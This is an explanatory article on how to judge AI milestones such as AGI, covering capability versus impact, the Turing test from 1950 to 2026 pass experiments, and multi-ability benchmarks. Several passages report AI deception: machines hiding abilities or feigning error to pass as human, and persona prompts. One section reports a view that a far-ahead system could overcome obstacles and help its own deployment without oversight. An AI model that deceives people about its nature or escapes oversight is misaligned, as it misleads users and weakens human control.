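# Judging AI milestones: whether capability at release predicts public impact, and how to tell when a threshold has been reached

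## What is being judged: a system's abilities, its release and its effects

A milestone in artificial intelligence (AI) is a named point of progress that people treat as significant. Examples include passing the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone, and building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as humans across a wide range of tasks. When a developer releases a new system, people ask whether it has reached such a milestone and how it will affect jobs, prices, safety and politics. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), both questions came up in September 2026 over OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, after OpenAI's president and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived.

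Judging a system's abilities takes different evidence from judging its effects. A test measures one system on one day, under conditions the tester chose. The system's effects depend on who gets access to it, what they build with it and what laws, employers and the developer allow, and most of that happens after the test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that was drafted by language models and checked by people, gives the hypothetical example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be correct, because the researcher is forecasting what AI will be able to do and the economist is forecasting its effect on work.

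### The terms

Capability means what a system can do on specified tasks under stated conditions. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real use, adds that the system must perform the tasks reliably. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use chess to illustrate why the conditions matter. Language models on their own play chess moderately well at best, but a model that can search the internet and run code can download a chess engine and play at a superhuman level. Whether a model plays superhuman chess therefore depends on its harness, the software that supplies it with prompts, tools and memory.

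A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. A threshold is the stated value or condition that counts as reaching a milestone, such as a certain score on a benchmark. People often name a milestone without stating its threshold, and much of the disagreement about AGI arises from this.

Release is the date on which people outside the developer first get access to a system, whether the access is general or restricted. In the stages that Sarma and colleagues distinguish, release comes after a capability has existed inside the company that built the system, perhaps for months, and before it becomes part of widely used products and workflows. Measurable changes in productivity, labour markets or national security come later still, if at all. Release can also be partial. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber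 skills improve* reports that OpenAI kept Astra's most dangerous cybersecurity abilities for a small group of vetted users. A score that reflects the full model therefore overstates what the public received.

Public impact means the changes a system causes outside its developer, whether in work, output, prices, safety, institutions or beliefs. These changes need not be improvements. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) warns against confusing capability with productivity or welfare, since organisations can automate more and more without lasting productivity gains.

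Learning to drive illustrates the differences between these terms. The driving test, with its set manoeuvres and marking sheet, is the benchmark. Capability is what the learner can do in that car, on those roads, with an examiner alongside. The pass mark is the threshold, and becoming a qualified driver is the milestone. The licence corresponds to release, because it lets the driver onto public roads alone. Public impact is the number of road deaths, which cannot be worked out from marking sheets alone because it also depends on how far people drive, speed limits, how well cars protect their occupants and how many drivers drink. Requiring seat belts, for example, can reduce deaths without any change to the test.

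Unlike a driving licence, which puts one more driver on the road, the release of an AI system can put many copies of the same system, with the same faults, into use at once.

AGI is the hardest of the terms to define. "About as capable as humans" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that these unstated choices largely determine whether a system is judged to be AGI. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point, because people differ in education, culture and the tools available to them. That goes too far for practical purposes, since a tester can set a reference point by naming a comparison group and giving it the same tools and time as the machine, but it does show that this step is necessary.

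Breadth and level of performance also vary independently. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Musser contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but could barely put a sentence together. Someone who cares mainly about breadth can therefore date AGI to several years ago, while someone who also wants expert performance can say it has not arrived.

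### Capability and power

Much of what people hope or fear from AGI concerns its effects on the world. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore distinguish capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, from power, the ability to modify the environment. They regard capability as a property of the system, while power depends on how people arrange the setting in which the system works.

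Narayanan and Kapoor use as their example a description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. It includes proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and producing difficult software from scratch, which are capabilities of the system itself. It also includes taking actions on the internet, giving directions to people, ordering materials and directing experiments, which require somebody to supply accounts, money, laboratory access and authority. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that people can let capability rise and still withhold the power to act without human oversight.

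*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) observes that even a narrow ability can have large consequences when it operates through a powerful interface or influences a critical decision, and that several moderate abilities may support effective action within a suitable workflow. For example, a mediocre model with authority to release payments can do more damage than a far more capable one that only answers questions.

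The line between the two is less clear than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Their own chess example shows that what a system can do depends on the tools people give it, so capability also depends partly on the environment. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written with people who expect much faster change, they treat AGI itself as a joint property of the system and its environment, which fits the chess example better.

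A deeper disagreement is about whether people will keep control of the environment as AI becomes more capable. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that talk of power obscures a plain fact about intelligence, which is that disputes over how to measure it stop mattering once the gap in ability is large enough. Similarly, people can argue over whether a long thin snake is larger than a man, but nobody needs a theory of size to know that a jumbo jet is. On this view, a developer with a system that far ahead could use it to overcome other obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Sarma and colleagues also accept that sufficiently capable systems might help along their own deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that businesses have strong reasons not to deploy AI without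 adequate oversight and that regulation can strengthen those reasons.

No definition can settle that dispute, because it depends on how firms, governments and future systems will behave. The distinction between capability and power is still useful because assessing each requires different information. Test results are evidence of capability, but an assessor of power needs to know which accounts and tools the system has, what it may do without approval and who can stop it.

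### Three kinds of definition

Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI by whether they refer to a system's impact on the world, its internal workings, or its behaviour in controlled settings. They find a serious flaw in each type.

*AGI is not a milestone* takes its example of a definition by impact from OpenAI's Charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The paper calls it a category error to test for this in a laboratory, because the definition describes the state of the world. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets AI systems run large experiments on people. If society refuses, as the paper argues it should, the system would fail the standard whatever its abilities. It is also only possible to tell that such a definition has been met once the technology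 has spread, which is too late for a warning. Transformative AI, a term for AI whose effects rival those of the industrial revolution, is also defined by impact.

Definitions based on internal workings depend on whether a system understands cause and effect, reasons, plans and acquires skills as people do. Researchers struggle to observe any of this, so they use behaviour as a proxy, and engineers then build systems that pass the behavioural test without working in the intended way. Narayanan and Kapoor also set these definitions aside because AI is jagged, meaning far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others, and they expect it to transform things long before it resembles a human mind in every respect. Setting the definitions aside suits people who want to anticipate AI's effects, but a cognitive scientist who wants to know how a machine thinks has no reason to do so.

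Most definitions in use rest on behaviour in controlled settings, usually benchmark scores. Their great advantage is that people can apply them on the day of release. Their weakness is that developers can build systems that beat the benchmark but are of little use outside it. In slides for a World Bank event, Narayanan notes that AI can pass the bar examination, but that lawyers' daily work does not consist of answering bar examination questions.

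Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind have proposed a way to reduce that weakness. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they argued in 2023 that deployment should not be a criterion of AGI, because legal, ethical and safety constraints can hold back a system for reasons unrelated to its ability. They wanted the test tasks to have real social, economic or artistic value. On this approach, the medical researcher's case is no longer a paradox, because the system may be able to do much of the job even though nobody lets it. The approach does not resolve Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that nobody can build a convincing enough replica of a real workplace. Realistic tasks make a test more like a job, but a good score on them is still better evidence of capability than of impact.

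A single sentence can also fall under two of these headings. Narayanan and Kapoor read the Charter's words as a statement about the world, while Sarma and colleagues adopt a similar formula and say it emphasises measurable task performance. The difference is whether "outperform" means that systems could do the work better under test or are doing it better in the economy. The two may be years apart, so anyone who writes a standard has to say which one it requires.

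### What an easy milestone looks like

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI is not a milestone in the way the atomic bomb was, although people often speak of it as a similar goal that a large project either reaches or does not. The bomb made sense as a milestone for the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built it, because success was observable and the effect was immediate. The explosion was unmistakable, and the weapon contributed to a quick end to the Second World War and then reshaped world politics. In their view, AGI has neither property, because no particular level of capability stands out and slow adoption delays its effects.

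A clear threshold makes it easy to tell when a milestone has been reached, but it doesn't show how much the milestone matters. When programs beat the best human players at chess and Go, everybody could see the result because the games have rules and a winner, but the economy changed little. According to Musser, the field responded to such advances by redrawing the boundary between machine and human to keep the two separate.

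The essay's claim is narrower than its title suggests. It concedes that AI systems might one day improve their successors without limit, which could have sudden effects, and it supports early warning of this, but adds that definitions of AGI do not capture this ability. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes plans for a system to identify when AI agents cross capability thresholds in particular domains. It calls such thresholds necessary but not always sufficient for impact. Both pieces object to the idea of a single general threshold that would bring all the consequences at once. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who is more worried about its dangers, shares some of that doubt. In Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), he calls the idea of AGI reaching human level meaningless now, because systems will be very weak in some ways and dangerous in the wrong hands.

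### Which standard for which decision

If no single threshold serves every purpose, the choice of standard has to start from the decision that depends on it. A contract that gives one party new rights once AGI exists needs a condition that both parties, and if necessary a court, can check. Whether that condition captures the essence of intelligence matters less to the parties. Aguilera Briones argues more generally that nobody can adjudicate such rights, or regulatory triggers, until someone has defined the category they refer to.

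Safety measures have to be based on specific capabilities. Sarma and colleagues note that systems well short of general intelligence might pose serious risks in hacking or biological research, and that these risks can arise before a system is in wide use. A safety team that waited for AGI, or for visible harm, could act too late. Labour and education policymakers can wait to see what happens to jobs and productivity, because those changes leave more time to adjust. Which signal should prompt action depends on how the harm from acting too early compares with the harm from acting too late.

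A business deciding whether to invest in an AI system needs evidence from the work it wants the system to do. A firm that wants to automate claims handling learns little from a mathematics score, and *AGI is not a milestone* advises businesses to run careful experiments on their own key processes. A scientific claim about general intelligence needs an explicit description of the ability and results that other people can check, but it does not depend on sales or adoption.

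The choice has practical consequences. Sarma and colleagues cite RAND exercises from 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a company's declaration of AGI is not actionable, which is surely right when there is no agreed definition behind it. A threshold defined in a contract or a safety policy is actionable, because people have settled in advance what they will do when a system crosses it.

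### The order of the work

Judging a system properly means doing five things in order:

1. Choose a standard that fits the decision.
2. Write it down, with the tasks, the human comparison group, the tools, the required success rate and the evidence that will count.
3. Measure the system under those conditions and record which version and harness the testers used.
4. Estimate the effects separately, from access, products, permissions and likely adoption, because whether a system will transform anything is still open on the day of its release.
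5. Decide whether the system has crossed the threshold, and name the standard along with the verdict.

Writing the standard before measuring makes it harder for an enthusiast to pick a test that the system passed, or for a sceptic to pick one that it failed. The AGI Society found that the claims about Astra came with no definition, test or threshold, so it had to compare the model afterwards with proposals that ranged from Turing's imitation game to a list of ten difficult tasks. Estimating effects separately prevents people from treating a high score as a forecast of those effects, or slow adoption as proof that the system cannot do the work.

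## Tests by conversation, from Turing's 1950 proposal to 2026

The oldest standard that people have applied to GPT-6 Astra is the imitation game, which the British mathematician Alan Turing described in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing wanted to know whether machines can think, but he distrusted the question. He argued that if the ordinary use of "machine" and "think" fixed their meaning, an opinion poll could settle the matter, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with one about how well a machine would do in the game.

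### The imitation game

The game has these steps:

1. A man, a woman and an interrogator take part. The interrogator sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y.
2. The interrogator puts questions to both and receives typewritten answers, so that voices give nothing away.
3. The man tries to make the interrogator mistake him for the woman. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth.
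4. The interrogator says which is the man and which is the woman.
5. A machine takes the man's place. The experimenter then asks whether interrogators go wrong as often as they did with the man and the woman.

Later in the paper, Turing changes the machine's opponent from a woman to a man. Most modern versions leave out the question of sex and ask the interrogator to find the human. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) uses step 5 as the scoring rule, so the machine passes if interrogators are no better at spotting it than at spotting the man.

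Typed answers keep appearance and physical skill out of the contest. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in a beauty competition, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. In his sample questions and answers, the imagined machine declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, solves a chess problem, and takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764. Its answer, 105,621, is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he explains later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

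### Two predictions

Turing then made two predictions. The first was that in about fifty years, computers with about 10⁹ bits of storage (roughly 125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. In other words, the machine would fool the interrogator at least 30 per cent of the time.

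The second prediction was that by the end of the century the use of words and "general educated opinion" would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. This is a forecast about public opinion, and no score in the game can confirm it. *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, in The New Atlantis, also reads it as a claim about how the public would come to talk. Either prediction could come true without the other. An experimenter can check the first with some volunteers and a clock, but checking the second requires finding out how people use the word "thinking".

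Turing refused to let a poll decide whether machines think, yet he forecast what such a poll would find. The two positions are consistent because he regarded the original question as too meaningless to discuss. A change in how people used the word "think" would therefore be evidence about people rather than machines.

Both are predictions rather than pass marks, although people have often used the first as a pass mark. Temtsin and colleagues point out that the five minutes and the 70 per cent describe how far Turing expected machines to have come by about 2000. In 1952 he said it would be at least 100 years before a machine passed. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he never said how long the game should last or how many times to play it, and scholars still disagree about how to score it.

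### What a pass was supposed to show

The main attraction of the game was its breadth. Turing thought that questions and answers could bring in almost any field of human activity, so the interrogator can move from poetry to chess to arithmetic without warning. A program that only plays chess can't answer once the subject changes. A short conversation covers few subjects, but because they aren't known in advance, the game samples general ability.

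Conversation also allows follow-up questions, which would soon exhaust a stored list of answers. Turing compared the game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the interrogator asks a machine that has written a sonnet whether "a winter's day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line. The machine replies that it would scan, but that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The interrogator then points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and the machine has to answer that too.

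Philosophers disagree about what passing the Turing test would prove, and *The Turing Test*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes three views. On the behaviourist view, thinking is nothing more than behaving as if one thinks, so a machine that passes does think. On the inductive view, a pass is evidence that the machine imitates or duplicates the relevant features of a thinking person's brain. On the response-dependence view, a machine thinks if people react to it in the game as a thinking thing. Someone asking about AGI needs only a weaker version of the inductive view, in which good performance on unpredictable questions is evidence of ability on other tasks. The strength of that evidence depends on what the interrogators ask.

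Turing thought losing the game showed much less than winning it, because a machine might think in a way very unlike a person's and lose for that reason. He called this a very strong objection to the test, but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play well.

### Three objections

Critics object that the game rewards deception. The machine succeeds by convincing the interrogator that it is human, and it has to hide any ability that people lack. Turing's machine, for example, can add perfectly but must pretend that it can't. A developer who wants to sell a useful assistant would aim for nearly the opposite, a system that calculates correctly and admits to being a machine.

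A second objection is that people are easy to fool. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum finished ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what a user typed and turning the user's words back into questions. It did not understand the conversation, yet some users believed it understood them. Researchers now call the tendency to read human qualities into simple programs the "ELIZA effect".

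In 2014 the University of Reading held a contest in which a chatbot called Eugene Goostman persuaded about a third of the judges that it was human. The organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test because it had beaten the 30 per cent implied by Turing's first prediction. Temtsin and colleagues object that this treats a forecast as a pass mark. The programmers had also presented Goostman as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, so judges may have forgiven its poor English and patchy knowledge. This persona weakened the test where it should have been strongest, because a bad answer about history or physics did little to help a judge tell a machine from a child.

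The Loebner Prize, a competition for chatbots that ran from 1991 to 2019, originally offered its grand prize for passing a two-player version of Turing's game. According to Temtsin and colleagues, the organisers later raised the requirement to a test that also requires a robot body, partly because some chatbots were getting better at the game without showing any capacity for thought.

The third objection is that behaviour may not reveal how an answer was produced. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, imagines a person who knows no Chinese but gives sensible written replies by following a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. Searle concluded that following such rules is not understanding. Turing had earlier answered a similar objection from the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who wanted a machine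 to write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, if this standard were taken to its extreme, nobody could know that other people think, since nobody can feel another person's thoughts.

That is a good answer to someone who demands certainty about a machine's inner life. It is less useful against the practical worry that a system may reach the right answers by a shortcut that fails on slightly different questions. Follow-up questions can expose such shortcuts, but only if interrogators ask them.

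### The first pass in a controlled experiment

For most of the test's history these arguments were hypothetical, because no machine could pass a properly controlled version. Early results with large language models came from two-party tests, in which the judge talks to one partner and says whether it is human. In one 2024 study, judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time, but according to Temtsin and colleagues the same judges recognised real people only 67 per cent of the time, so the result is not clearly a pass. A two-party judge has nobody to compare the machine with and may be generous or suspicious towards everyone.

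Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) was the first paper to report a pass in the harder three-party game. They published the work in the journal PNAS in May 2026 as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, adding a third experiment with longer conversations.

Each interrogator chatted on a split screen with a human and a machine at once, and both tried to seem human. Messages could be no longer than 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies so that speed would not give it away. After at most five minutes, the interrogator chose the partner who seemed human, rated their confidence in the choice and explained it. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human partner.

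Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance, then ran the experiment first with 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and later with 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The two groups played 1,023 games that counted toward the results. The typical game had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes.

The researchers gave the language models one of two sets of instructions. In the plain version, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and they supplied recent news and details of the experiment. In the persona version, they also told it to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows the share of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human.

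| System | Instructions | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B (Meta) | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | Plain | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Plain | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None (fixed rules) | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Plain | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4o was tested only with the plain instructions, so its 21 per cent is comparable to the 36 per cent GPT-4.5 scored with those instructions, not the 73 per cent it scored with a persona. The persona accounts for most of the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

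### What 50 per cent means

Every game contains one human and one machine, and the interrogator must pick which is the human. An interrogator guessing at random would pick the machine half the time. A rate of 50 per cent therefore means that interrogators could not tell the two apart from the conversation, and a rate well below 50 per cent means that they could.

A machine could also meet this 50 per cent standard because interrogators were bored or careless. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this. Interrogators picked the human over ELIZA about three times in four, so they were paying enough attention to catch a weak program. But ELIZA, which dates from the 1960s, still won nearly a quarter of its games, and GPT-4o did no better. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be AI.

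When interrogators pick the machine as the human more than 50 per cent of the time, they have detected a difference between the two partners but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. They picked GPT-4.5 in 73 per cent of cases. An interrogator who reversed every verdict would have been right at that same rate, so GPT-4.5 was, strictly speaking, distinguishable from people. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that this is puzzling and reply that real people also vary in how human they seem to strangers, so a machine can seem more typical than most of them. In their account, the test measures how well a partner fits the interrogator's idea of a human, or departs from the interrogator's idea of an AI.

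LLaMA came closer to being indistinguishable from a person, but the evidence is weaker. Undergraduates judged it to be the human in 45 per cent of 108 games. That is not reliably different from 50 per cent, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest ability to spot it.

Turing's first prediction is much easier to meet, since it requires interrogators to be wrong at least 30 per cent of the time. Both modern models met that threshold overall even with the plain instructions, although they fell slightly short among the undergraduates. With the persona, they easily exceeded it in both groups. On this evidence, the prediction came true about 25 years late.

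### How much depended on the persona

The drop from 73 to 36 per cent raises the objection made against Goostman, that the program succeeded because of its disguise. Jones and Bergen answer that every program needs some instructions, and that a language model with none would say it was an AI. They also argue that stylistic tricks can't fully explain the result, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person in the same game.

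The first answer is sound, since capability always means capability under stated conditions. The second is weaker. The human partners were not told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, and Jones and Bergen concede that the humans might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had been. Bergen draws a more modest conclusion in UC San Diego's press release, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, saying that the models can appear human but are not so good at working out how to do so.

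By contrast, GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, clearly failed a stricter experiment. Temtsin and colleagues invited people at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand to play Turing's game with no time limit. They left computer scientists and philosophers out of the machine games because Turing had said in 1952 that interrogators should not be experts. They also ran the original game between a man and a woman, to get the comparison Turing asked for. In 37 games of each kind, interrogators correctly identified the computer 97 per cent of the time and the man only 43 per cent of the time.

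Temtsin and colleagues attribute earlier passes to the five-minute limit, and their own games against the computer lasted 14 minutes on average. However, they found no significant link between the length of a game and the accuracy of the verdict. Their instructions to GPT-4-Turbo may matter more. They told it to answer in formal language, in no more than two sentences, and seldom to ask a question back, which is not how students usually chat. The newer model and more convincing persona in the San Diego experiments are at least as likely as the time limit to explain the difference. The man–woman games also support Jones and Bergen's choice of pass mark, because 43 per cent was not significantly different from chance.

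### What the interrogators asked

The argument from breadth depends on interrogators using the freedom that conversation gives them, which they mostly didn't do. Jones and Bergen found small talk in 61 per cent of games and questions about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. Only 12 per cent included any test of knowledge or reasoning, the sort of question Turing had imagined. When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned their partner's writing style or how smoothly the conversation went.

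Interrogators who picked a partner as the human because that partner did not know something were right more often than most. A machine that could discuss chess and poetry would have astonished people in 1950, but people now expect a computer to know more than they do.

Jones and Bergen therefore suggest that the test measures humanlikeness and does not directly measure intelligence, which fits the data well. This also means that a pass is weak evidence that a system could do a lawyer's or an engineer's work, because hardly anyone asked the systems to do anything difficult.

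### What followed the pass

Jones and Bergen did not conclude from the pass that general intelligence had arrived. They wrote that no single test of intelligence could be decisive and that theirs should count only alongside other evidence. Dolan (2026) wrote in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, a report for the psychology news site PsyPost, that passing does not show human intelligence or consciousness. In September 2026, eighteen months after the preprint, executives claimed that AGI had arrived, but they meant GPT-6 Astra, not the models that had passed.

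People raised objections about deception and gullible judges long before a machine passed the test, and the record of what interrogators asked gives a new reason to take those objections seriously. The history of the Loebner Prize does lend some support to the cynical view that people changed the standard once a machine had met it.

Dolan reported a pass but cautioned readers against calling the machine intelligent. This suggests that people who say machines think can still expect to be contradicted, contrary to Turing's second prediction. But one article is weak evidence about educated opinion, and only surveys or studies of everyday usage could settle the question.

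The result had little visible effect on the public beyond press coverage and a website where anyone can play the game. Neither the university's press release nor Dolan's report describes any resulting change in jobs, law or products. OpenAI had already retired GPT-4.5, the highest-scoring model, by the time of the third experiment.

UC San Diego quotes Bergen's worry that people will use bots that can pass as human to extract social security numbers, win votes or sell products, and Jones advises people to be much less confident that a stranger online is human. Jones and Bergen add that machines could take over parts of jobs that consist of brief conversations, and could displace friendships and romances. None of these uses or effects depended on the experiment, since a fraudster could have written a persona prompt without reading the paper. A machine also doesn't need to pass as human to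 replace a worker. A customer who knows that the helpdesk is automated may still get the refund, and the firm may still employ fewer people.

### Longer interviews and expert judges

Many people who don't accept the pass say that a fair test would give expert judges much more time. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor required hours of interviewing in their bet on the Turing test. Some evidence supports using longer tests and expert judges. In the five-minute games, interrogators did better against LLaMA when they talked for longer. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or used known tricks for making a language model ignore its instructions, methods an expert would try first.

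Jones and Bergen tested part of this reply in their third experiment, in which 205 Prolific participants played 396 games of 15 minutes each. With the persona, GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5, passed as the human in 59 per cent of games and LLaMA in 56 per cent. ELIZA fell to 17 per cent. Tripling the time helped people to spot ELIZA but not the stronger programs. Interrogators who reported knowing a lot about language models or using chatbots often were no more accurate than the rest.

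People who know about chatbots may still lack training in detecting them. Jones and Bergen did not try interviews of an hour or more, interrogators who specialize in AI or psychology, payment for correct verdicts, or practice with feedback. Any of these might lower the machines' scores. Temtsin and colleagues would object to using specialists, given what Turing said in 1952, but someone who wants a demanding standard for AGI need not follow Turing on that.

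Expert judges would ask harder questions, which would restore some of the breadth that the test loses when judges make small talk. But they would also identify machines by signs unrelated to ability. For example, an expert might type nonsense and recognize the machine by its unusually patient reply, which wouldn't show whether it can plan a project or learn a new skill. To test those abilities, it is simpler to give the machine the task without requiring it to pass as human.

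## Standards based on a range of mental abilities, and why they give different answers

A tester who no longer requires a machine to pass as human must still decide which tasks it should do and how well. Researchers have made four influential proposals since 2019, each with a different standard: skilled performance on most tasks, the full range of an educated adult's mental abilities, efficiency at learning something new, and a measured rank among ordinary people on each ability.

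### Levels of performance and breadth

The Google DeepMind paper "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AI systems on two scales. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it performs that well.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
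| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, a chess program | None |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins | None |

A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. It doesn't need to have a body or be deployed. The percentiles cover only people who have the relevant skill, so a tester compares a system's written English with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

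In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models were competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at most other tasks, which made them "Emerging AGI" overall. People still quote that rating, but it describes the models of 2023. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" is closest to what most earlier definitions meant by AGI.

The word "most" is hard to apply. Morris and colleagues say that clear classification would need a standardised set of tasks, which they don't supply. Without one, the result depends on how the tester divides up the tasks. For example, a tester who lists twenty kinds of programming and one kind of memory will find that a good programmer does most tasks well.

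### The profile of an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) avoids that problem by taking its list of abilities from psychology. It defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its ten domains, which include reasoning, memory and perception, come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists derived from how people's test scores vary together. Each domain counts for 10 per cent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57 per cent. Both did well in the domains that depend most on knowledge and badly at storing long-term memories.

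The domains predate the dispute about AI, so nobody can accuse a developer or a critic of choosing them to suit a particular model. Aguilera Briones credits the approach for this but warns that a test validated on people may not measure the same thing in a machine. A large vocabulary is a fair sign of reasoning ability in a person because the two tend to go together, but in a language model it may only reflect training on a lot of text.

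A score of 57 per cent doesn't mean that GPT-5 outperformed 57 per cent of adults or that developers had finished 57 per cent of the work. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an AI Frontiers article by two of the paper's authors, also says that they don't claim to have captured exactly what other forecasters have in mind. They offer a precise target so that people can compare forecasts.

### Efficiency at learning

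The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for, rather than as a level of performance. A developer can raise performance on a known task by adding training data, but that improvement is little evidence of how the system would cope with an unknown task.

Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmark is meant to test this with puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a hidden rule has changed them, and the test-taker must apply the rule to a new grid (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*). People usually see the pattern in seconds. Aguilera Briones reports that the best entry in a 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of the second version's private puzzles. The third version, launched in March 2026, puts systems in unfamiliar interactive environments where they must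 work out the goal themselves. Scores rose steeply over the next six months.

Critics suspect that ARC-AGI measures a talent for one kind of puzzle. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) found that models with higher ARC-AGI scores did not necessarily do better on LMArena, a ranking based on which answers people prefer. That is a reason not to use ARC-AGI to choose an assistant, but it is weaker evidence against Chollet's definition, because people can prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to how fast the model learns.

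### Comparison with a sample of people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) sets out a newer Google DeepMind framework of ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition.

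The main addition is a measured human baseline. A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks as the system, with the same instructions and tools. The tester would calculate the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms on each faculty. The tasks should be private so that developers can't train on them, and an outside party should check the tasks and the results.

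Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would probably perform well in many real-world settings. Kahn goes further, reporting that they would require this of AGI. Even if a system scored in the 99th percentile on every faculty, they would want further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions. They have not scored any real system, and they say that good tests are still scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. According to Kahn, DeepMind offered a $200,000 prize pool for help in building the weakest of these tests.

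### One set of scores, several verdicts

People who agree on which abilities to test and how to test them can still reach opposite verdicts if they combine the scores differently. Suppose a system outperforms 99 per cent of a representative sample of adults on knowledge, 95 per cent on writing, 92 per cent on reasoning, 60 per cent on social understanding and 14 per cent on long-term memory.

| Rule | Median person as reference (50) | Expert as reference (90) |
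|---|---|---|
| The average must reach the mark | Pass (72) | Fail (72) |
| Most scores must reach the mark | Pass (four of five) | Pass (three of five) |
| Every score must reach the mark | Fail (memory) | Fail (memory and social understanding) |

The table defines an expert as someone at the 90th percentile of all adults, which makes the standard easier for the system to meet. If the tester compared the system's writing only with that of professional writers, its score of 95 might fall to 40, and similar drops in other abilities could turn the two passes in the middle row into fails.

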